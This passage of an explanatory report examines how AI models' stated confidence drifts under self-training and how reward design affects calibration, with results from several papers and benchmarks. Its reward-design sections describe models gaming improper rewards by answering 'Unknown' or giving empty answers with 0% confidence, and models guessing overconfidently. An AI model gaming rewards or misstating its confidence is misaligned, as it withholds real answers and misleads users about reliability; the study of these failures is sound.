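Changes in confidence were harder to measure because the original model was already very overconfident. Its average confidence was 96.3%, which left little room for an increase, and its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.391 rose by only 0.015. Sumit and colleagues therefore recalibrated the original model first. They used the correct answers to fit a temperature on half of the test questions, checked it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The average temperature was 10.5, which would reduce 99.9% confidence to about 66% on a question with two possible answers.

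They then applied the same temperature to the model from the fifth round. Its average confidence was now 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. This drift did little damage to overall calibration. The model's ECE was 0.090 with the old temperature, and fitting a new one to the correct answers would have lowered it only to 0.089.

The damage was greater among the model's most confident answers. In the most confident fifth, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, so the average number of errors in 120 questions rose from 16 to 24. A client who acted only on those answers would make 50% more mistakes, even though the model's overall accuracy had hardly changed.

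### Why confidence rose

Self-training doesn't have to sharpen a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% chance and answer B a 30% chance, then trains on one answer drawn at random with those probabilities. Training on A raises A's log-odds in proportion to 0.3, the probability the model gave B. Training on B lowers A's log-odds in proportion to 0.7. These effects cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

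This is true however many answers are possible. In general, training moves a model along the gradient of ln *p*(*y*), which is the direction that makes the sampled answer *y* more likely. Averaged over the model's own answers, the gradient is

Σ *p*(*y*)∇ln *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Dawid's coherent forecaster expects her errors to cancel in a similar way. Majority voting breaks the balance by rewarding only A, so the upward push of 0.7 × 0.3 has nothing to offset it.

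The argument covers only the average effect of a single update, and individual runs can still drift at random. But it implies that systematic sharpening must come from some departure from training on exact random samples, and Sumit and colleagues found two such departures.

The larger one was fitting the model to each answer twice. The first pass moves the model towards the answer, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the model's current probabilities. The second pass pulls the model further towards it.

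The other was top-p, a common sampling method that removes the least likely tokens before choosing one. With the usual setting of 95%, the sampler always picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 95%. This happened at 73% of steps in the first round and at 90% after five rounds. The rarer tokens that would have counteracted the sharpening never appear in the model's training data, so sharpening made the truncation more severe, which caused more sharpening.

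Under the standard procedure, the average entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds. Sampling without truncation slowed the fall, and training on each answer only once slowed it more. Training twice on a random half of the answers takes the same number of steps as training once on all of them, but it slowed the fall less. Fewer training steps therefore don't fully explain the benefit of training on each answer once.

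With both changes, entropy stayed almost flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the fifth, as expected from the zero-gradient argument. But this was a single run, and the resulting model was *underconfident* by 7.3 percentage points on the multiple-choice test. Keeping a model's written answers equally varied doesn't guarantee that its confidence on another task will stay calibrated.

Selecting training data by confidence seems to make drift worse. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of the answers the model was surest of, its drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. They tried only one selection rule with one random seed, and they present the result as a warning. It fits the explanation, though, because choosing confident answers removes the ones that would offset sharpening.

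### Recalibrating without labels

If self-training mostly changes the general level of confidence, a new temperature after each round should undo most of the change. Sumit and colleagues chose this temperature without new correct answers, by matching the model's average entropy on the test questions to that of the recalibrated original model.

The table shows the results of the standard procedure and four alternatives after five rounds. The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. The last version replaced half of the model's own answers with the questions' published reference answers.

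| Training method | Confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy of most confident fifth | ECE, original temperature | ECE, label-free temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, two passes | +0.049 | 0.800 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | −0.017 | 0.844 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.831 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.908 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.881 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

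The correction matters most for the last two methods, which left the model badly underconfident. Focal loss also improved AUROC to 0.742, so combining it with the correction gave better discrimination than the standard procedure at about the same ECE. In nearly every version tested, the label-free temperature gave an ECE within 0.010 of that from a temperature fitted to the correct answers. After training on reference answers alone, a larger model with eight billion parameters had an ECE of 0.247 with its old temperature and 0.057 with the label-free one.

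The method needs labels only for its first step, in which the researchers recalibrate the original model against correct answers and take the target entropy from the result. Without those answers, they would have preserved the original model's 96.3% average confidence and 57.3% accuracy.

The method also relies on accuracy staying about the same. Suppose self-training had reduced accuracy to 40%, as could happen in the kind of collapse He and colleagues observed. Matching the old entropy would have kept average confidence near 57%, leaving the model about 17 points overconfident. If accuracy had risen to 75%, the same correction would have made the model underconfident. Researchers could detect either error only by checking the model's confidence against new outcomes.

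### What the favourable theorems assume

Some theoretical results seem to contradict these warnings. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors grow exponentially when models train repeatedly on generated data without enough real data. It also proves that a model can prevent this by filtering its outputs by its own confidence, even with no further real data.

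Their method has a more stable judge than the loop that Sumit and colleagues tested. According to Sumit and colleagues, the original model scores several candidate answers to each question and stays fixed while its successors change. In their own loop, the judge changed along with the model. The two results also concern different dangers, since a model can keep its performance, and so avoid collapse, while becoming overconfident.

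Three of the same researchers went on to study a model that uses its own log-probability as the reward for an answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. They describe the starting model by κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its likeliest answer. If the likeliest answer always has a 1% chance, κ₀ is 100. After *T* rounds with *n* samples each, the probability that the model gives its own likeliest answer a chance of 1 − δ or less is at most about

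(1/(γδ√*n*)) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀/(1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)]

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here *c* is the lowest probability that the model gives its likeliest answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are above zero, and that the best possible model is among those that training can reach.

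The second term in the brackets contains the influence of the starting model, which shrinks quickly with extra rounds. With 10,000 samples and *c* = 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3. A single round doesn't get this reduction, and the paper proves that it can fail often if κ₀ is large compared with *n*.

But "failure" in this theorem means that the model has low confidence in its most probable answer. A model that assigned 99.9% probability to a false answer on every question would count as a complete success. The theorem is therefore compatible with He and colleagues' result, since both describe a model's confidence increasing in the answers it already rates most probable, which improves accuracy only if those answers are mostly right.

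In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) checked confidence against correct answers as two language models criticized and revised their own answers over several rounds, mostly through prompting without further training. They found that the models became increasingly overconfident. They then tried temperature scaling before the first round, after every round, or once at the end. In the abstract they favour scaling after every round, but in the detailed results and conclusion they report the lowest expected calibration error for scaling once at the end.

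That ordering makes sense because each revision can shift the model's confidence and leave an earlier correction out of date. Correcting at the start helped the stronger model become more accurate but didn't keep it calibrated. The result supports recalibrating a self-trained system, but the correction relies on comparing confidence with actual accuracy, not on the model's judgement alone.

A model can become more overconfident even when it is trained only on its own successful reasoning. According to *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), repeating this training raises the model's accuracy but makes it worse at representing uncertainty.

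An independent check on a model's answers at least limits how far errors can compound. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) contrasts closed loops, in which a model trains mainly on its own output, with training that uses a strict verifier such as Lean or some other stable reference. Closed loops tend to lose rare material and reinforce errors, while training with a strict verifier or stable reference has produced lasting gains. According to Sumit and colleagues, however, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that gains from an outside verifier level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

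A model's own judgement can be a useful check when verifying an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. Models that learned from their own checks did better than models that learned from a certainty reward. A version of Qwen3-1.7B that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of the two prompts the researchers used to request the check. The analyst can't check most of its forecasts this way, because arithmetic can't establish who will win a court case.

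## What happens when training scores confidence against known answers?

A developer can train a model on questions with known answers instead of rewarding it for its own certainty. A program checks each answer and calculates a reward. A reward based only on the answer doesn't train the model to state its confidence honestly. Including the stated confidence in the reward can correct overconfidence, but a badly chosen formula can teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

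### Why rewarding correctness encourages guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers that it doesn't know also gets 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Claiming to be 100% sure of the guess doesn't reduce the reward.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. Training for correctness alone raised its accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA questions from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its ECE afterwards was 0.37, equal to its error rate, as it would be if the model claimed certainty every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong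 ones no better than chance.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) for some threshold *t*. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering gives a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%. This discourages guessing, but it teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above the threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tried a similar scheme that gave 0.5 for abstaining, and the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.31.

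### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*z* − (*q* − *z*)²

This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

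*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model does best by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that its answer is right, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one that is 30% likely. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is never more than the expected reward for an answer given with *q* = *p*.

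RLCR's reward is also an average over many of Kalai's quizzes. Suppose a model that states *q* enters every quiz with a threshold below *q* and abstains from the rest, and suppose a quiz with threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*). A right answer then earns

∫₀^*q* 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀^*q* 2*t* d*t* = −*q*²

RLCR uses exactly these rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that every formula that encourages both honesty and effort is a weighted average of this kind, apart from constants added to the two rewards.

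The table shows RLCR's results on HotpotQA and, in a separate training run, on 15,000 mathematics problems. The third row adds a second model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
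| Correctness, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Its confidence scores became only slightly more informative. On HotpotQA, its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for stating 62.1% confidence in every answer (lower is better). In mathematics, the second model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but running two large models takes a lot of compute.

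RLCR also has the model write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before it states a confidence. This helped, but the reward mattered more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When a wrong answer pays better

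The logarithmic rule is also proper, but using it in place of the Brier penalty can ruin the model's answers. With equal weight on correctness and confidence, a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). A model that states its confidence honestly can expect

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65. A knowingly wrong answer with 0% confidence earns ln 1 = 0, so it scores higher on average than the model's best answer whenever that answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

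| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

When a model gives an answer with low confidence, it can score higher if the answer is wrong than if it is right. For example, under the logarithmic rule with a bonus of 1 for a right answer, a model that states 10% confidence scores −1.30 if it is right and −0.11 if it is wrong. To prevent this, the bonus must be at least as large as the extra penalty for being right at any stated confidence *q*. Under the Brier score, that extra penalty is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 1. Under the logarithmic rule, it is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

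A bounded penalty can still be too heavy. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for honesty is *p*(2*p* − 1), so giving up earns a higher reward whenever *p* is below 50%. The logarithmic rule can be made safe by giving it a low enough weight and keeping the model's confidence from going too close to 0. Tan and colleagues suggest a weight of about 0.19 with confidence limited to between 0.5% and 99.5%.

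*Beyond Binary Rewards* demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or answer "−1" with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it answered "−1" almost every time, which gave it a perfect Brier score and zero accuracy. When trained with RLCR's reward, it made real predictions, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

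On HotpotQA, accuracy was only slightly lower with the same logarithmic reward (59.5%) than with RLCR (62.1%). But the test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only on harder questions.

Tan and colleagues separated questions by difficulty to look for this. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

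| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Logarithmic penalty, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty, equal weight | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the equal-weight logarithmic penalty, the model lost about two thirds of its accuracy on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones. It had learned to write answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both this penalty and the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs removed, the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy only from 65.7% to 64.7%. A developer who tested a reward on fairly easy questions could therefore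 miss the problem.

### Choosing which error costs more

RLCR's reward penalises overstating confidence as much as understating it by the same amount. A hospital might prefer a model that errs towards caution. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more, including one that gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 90% confidence lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. They also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence.

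Researchers compared eight reward functions on three models and up to four sets of questions. The models' confidence generally shifted in the intended direction, and rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence. The one exception was a model that often failed to put its answers in the required format.

The cautious reward reduced accuracy on DeepMath. Qwen2.5-3B got 33% of the easy problems right after training with it, compared with 53% after training for correctness alone. The reward provably gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly, but the proof describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, which training doesn't always find.

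### Scoring the confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) uses the logarithmic rule with no bonus for correctness, which should make giving up even more rewarding. The method avoids this by splitting each attempt into two steps. The model first answers the question, and its answer becomes a fixed part of the input. The model then states its confidence, and training adjusts only how it does so. It can't gain by giving a worse answer, because the reward plays no part in choosing the answer.

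The model outputs its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward treats 10 as 99.9% and 0 as 0.1%, which keeps the penalty finite. The penalty for a wrong answer still rises from 2.3 at a confidence of 9 to 6.9 at 10, so 10 has a higher expected reward than 9 only if the answer is more than about 98% likely to be right.

Training Meta's Llama-3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe of the model's internal activity reached a slightly lower ECE of 0.019 but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.82. Other models also improved, though not always by as large a proportion. Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.15.

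Answering and stating confidence need to be trained separately. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* applied a reward for confidence alone to the model's whole response, the model began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When the reward applied only to the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08. This second method doesn't make the model better at answering, so a developer has to train that in a separate step.

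### Confidence stuck on a few numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for responses it produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models answering mathematics problems each stated a confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time, even though many of the answers were wrong. Training therefore has few chances to reward low confidence.

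Training pushes the model towards a confidence level in proportion to how often the model already states it and how much better it scores than the model's average. Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 40% of the time, and states its confidence as either 95% or 40%. If it says 40% in only one case out of 100, the push towards 40% is about 25 times weaker than if it said each number half the time.

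Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) but didn't raise its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The model shifted between a few commonly used confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, without learning which answers should get lower confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

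One remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence target halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is still 60%. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at every target level. The model learns confidence from all the attempts in this set, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

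With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE on eight sets of math problems fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy rose slightly, and four other training methods, including the one from *Rewarding Doubt*, also improved.

### Does the calibration carry over to unfamiliar questions?

Clients will rarely ask exactly the kind of question a model was trained on. The table compares ECE before and after training on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. Most figures are averages over several sets.

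| Method and model | Trained on | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | Trivia | 0.35 → 0.02 | Medicine: 0.45 → 0.11; common sense: 0.28 → 0.29 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| RLCR with preparation, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 |

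Some of the improvement in calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions. By contrast, training for correctness alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) on such questions from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics. But even when training scores confidence, the remaining errors are large. For comparison, the AI analyst that made overconfident "90%" forecasts had an ECE of only 0.065.

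Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that the model's calibration error (ECE) on common-sense questions hardly changed, but its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, which shows that discrimination can carry over even when calibration doesn't. A client with some known answers could use them to build a conversion table that corrects the model's confidence scores and keeps the better ranking.

The model's confidence scores also contradicted each other on unfamiliar questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* asked the model the same question repeatedly, averaged its confidence in each different answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often went higher on unfamiliar questions, although less so than after training for correctness alone.

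No method is clearly best. Wang and colleagues tested *Rewarding Doubt* and RLCR, both without their preparation, and measured expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. On unfamiliar questions, *Rewarding Doubt* had an ECE of 0.24 and RLCR had 0.31. On mathematics, *Rewarding Doubt* had 0.17 and RLCR had 0.14.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) try to improve RLCR by asking the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The reward falls with the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong. They trained three models on mathematics.

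| Model | Method | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
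| Llama-8B | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC did better than RLCR throughout. RLCR lost seven points of mathematics accuracy on Llama-8B, which is another case of training falling short of the theory. The reward checks only whether the final answer was right, not the reasoning.

The extra terms also make the reward improper. If each has a weight of 1, a model whose answer is 70% likely to be right does best by stating 58% for the answer and 40% for the reasoning. Smaller weights still push the stated numbers down, but by less. Since these models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, part of RL-ARC's advantage may come from this pressure to understate confidence. The same pressure would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

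### Matching the model or matching the truth

A stated confidence can accurately report how sure a model is, even if the model is wrong to be so sure. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call this faithful calibration and distinguish it from factual calibration, which compares confidence with the truth. They estimate a model's internal confidence by sampling several responses to the same question and checking how consistent they are. For example, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful, even though its answer is wrong.

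Their method, RLMF, works as follows.

1. The model writes several responses to a question and states a confidence for each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence from the consistency of its samples.
3. They calculate the share of sentences in which the stated and internal confidence roughly agree.
4. The model predicts this share for its own response.
5. If a response is more faithful than average, training reinforces it more strongly the more accurate the prediction was.

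Suppose three of the four sentences in a response agree, a share of 0.75. The faithfulness part of the training signal is multiplied by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is 1 minus the squared error of the model's prediction of that share. Predicting 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, while predicting 0.25 gives 1.75. The model's judgement of itself is therefore scored against its own consistency, not against the truth. Separate rewards for accuracy and factual calibration use the known answers.

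Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a factual question set, and tested them on ten question sets. The faithfulness score below runs from 0 to 1 (best). The Brier score compares the model's *internal* confidence with the truth, so it doesn't directly measure whether the stated numbers are accurate.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of internal confidence |
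|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Same rewards, no boost | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Same rewards, no boost | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The boost for accurate self-judgement made both models more faithful, but Llama's internal confidence was further from the truth with the boost than without it, while Qwen's was closer.

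Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback avoids the decline that often follows when models train on their own certainty. The experiment can't establish that, because the model was also rewarded for correct answers throughout. Even with those rewards, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 23% when the researchers chose the training questions at random. Normally, they asked the model to rate how faithfully it had expressed its uncertainty, then chose the questions with the highest and lowest ratings.

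A model that expresses its uncertainty more faithfully can still answer fewer questions correctly. The trained Llama scored 0.84 for faithfulness and answered 41% of the questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to express its uncertainty carefully, scored 0.70 but answered 78% correctly.

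## How well do AI systems' stated confidences match outcomes?

As of late 2026, leading language models are still badly overconfident on very hard questions. The best AI systems forecast real events about as accurately as skilled people, but this doesn't establish that the systems' probabilities are well calibrated.

### Confidence on very hard questions

Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 questions that specialists wrote in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each model answers and states its confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answer with the official one. The leaderboard's calibration error is a root mean square, in effect the square root of the calibration score K. The AI analyst's error by this measure would be 8.8 percentage points, compared with its ECE of 6.5 points.

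The table lists the highest-ranked models with a calibration figure in late 2026, then four older models from Scale's February 2026 results, as given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
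| Ranked 1st | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Ranked 2nd | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Ranked 3rd | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Ranked 5th | 44.5% | 51 | 55 |
| Ranked 6th | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

The third- and fifth-ranked models did little better than if they had claimed certainty every time. But the second-ranked model had almost the same accuracy as the third-ranked one, with less than half the calibration error, so overconfidence on this scale isn't inevitable.

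When the test first appeared, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. Much of the improvement in calibration since then could have come from higher accuracy, without any model lowering its stated confidence. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have cut its calibration error from 94 to 45 by raising its accuracy from 6% to 55%.

The test also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. A question was eligible only if several leading models had failed on it, or had done no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. This is like judging a weather forecaster only on days when her forecasts were wrong. Newer models weren't used in that selection, so it affects them only to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the older ones. But the questions are still unusually hard, and people also tend to be overconfident on hard questions.

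Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The encyclopedia article reports that in July 2025 the research group FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong official answers. The test's makers partly replicated the finding. The Center for AI Safety, which made the test with Scale, released a corrected version in September 2026. If 10% of the official answers to a set of questions were wrong, a model whose "90%" answers were right 90% of the time would be marked right on only about 81% of them.

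### Guessing and abstaining

Another widely quoted figure, the hallucination rate, is often taken for a measure of calibration. It comes from a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced for the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence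 Index* (November 17, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The rate does not account for how many questions a model gets right, so it can mislead readers about how often a user will get a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which readers can use to estimate the missing figures.

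| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 because it guesses on a slightly larger share of the questions it can't answer correctly. It still gives fewer wrong answers overall because there are fewer of those questions.

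These figures don't measure calibration, because none of them involves a stated probability. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 300 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 100 of them, a 60% chance on another 100 and a 20% chance on the rest. If it answers whenever its chance is above 50%, it gives 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones and abstains 100 times. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions, is 50/150, or 33%. If it answers only the questions on which it is 90% sure, it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones and abstains 200 times. The rate falls to 10/210, or about 5%, even though the model's confidence on each question, and therefore its calibration, is unchanged.

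The bolder policy has the higher net score, with 33 points against 27. As in Kalai's quiz with a 50% threshold, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. A client who would lose more from a wrong answer than she would gain from a right one should prefer the cautious policy.

A model can also abstain often yet be overconfident in the answers it gives. If it claims certainty on 50 answers, gets 45 of them right and declines to answer 50 other questions, its hallucination rate is only 9% (5 wrong answers out of the 55 questions it didn't answer correctly), but its stated confidence is ten percentage points higher than its accuracy on the questions it answered.

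Abstention is still worth measuring, and it can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

### Confidence read from output probabilities

Users can sometimes gauge a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next words, instead of asking it how sure it is. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested this in March on five open models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, they divided the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all the permitted options. For open-ended questions, they let the model answer, asked it whether the answer was correct, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next word.

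The models' average ECEs over seven sets of questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, and their average AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.81. Their stated confidences were therefore quite good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but were poor estimates of the probability that an answer was right. They tended to be close to either 0 or 100%.

This is a smaller error than on Humanity's Last Exam, but Xie and colleagues used much easier questions and didn't test confidence stated in words. A rougher comparison is possible on TriviaQA, where the five models' "Yes" probabilities had ECEs from 0.18 to 0.41. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.35 on TriviaQA before training. The models differ, but these results give no reason to think that output probabilities are automatically better calibrated than confidence stated in words. Many companies also don't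 give customers access to these probabilities.

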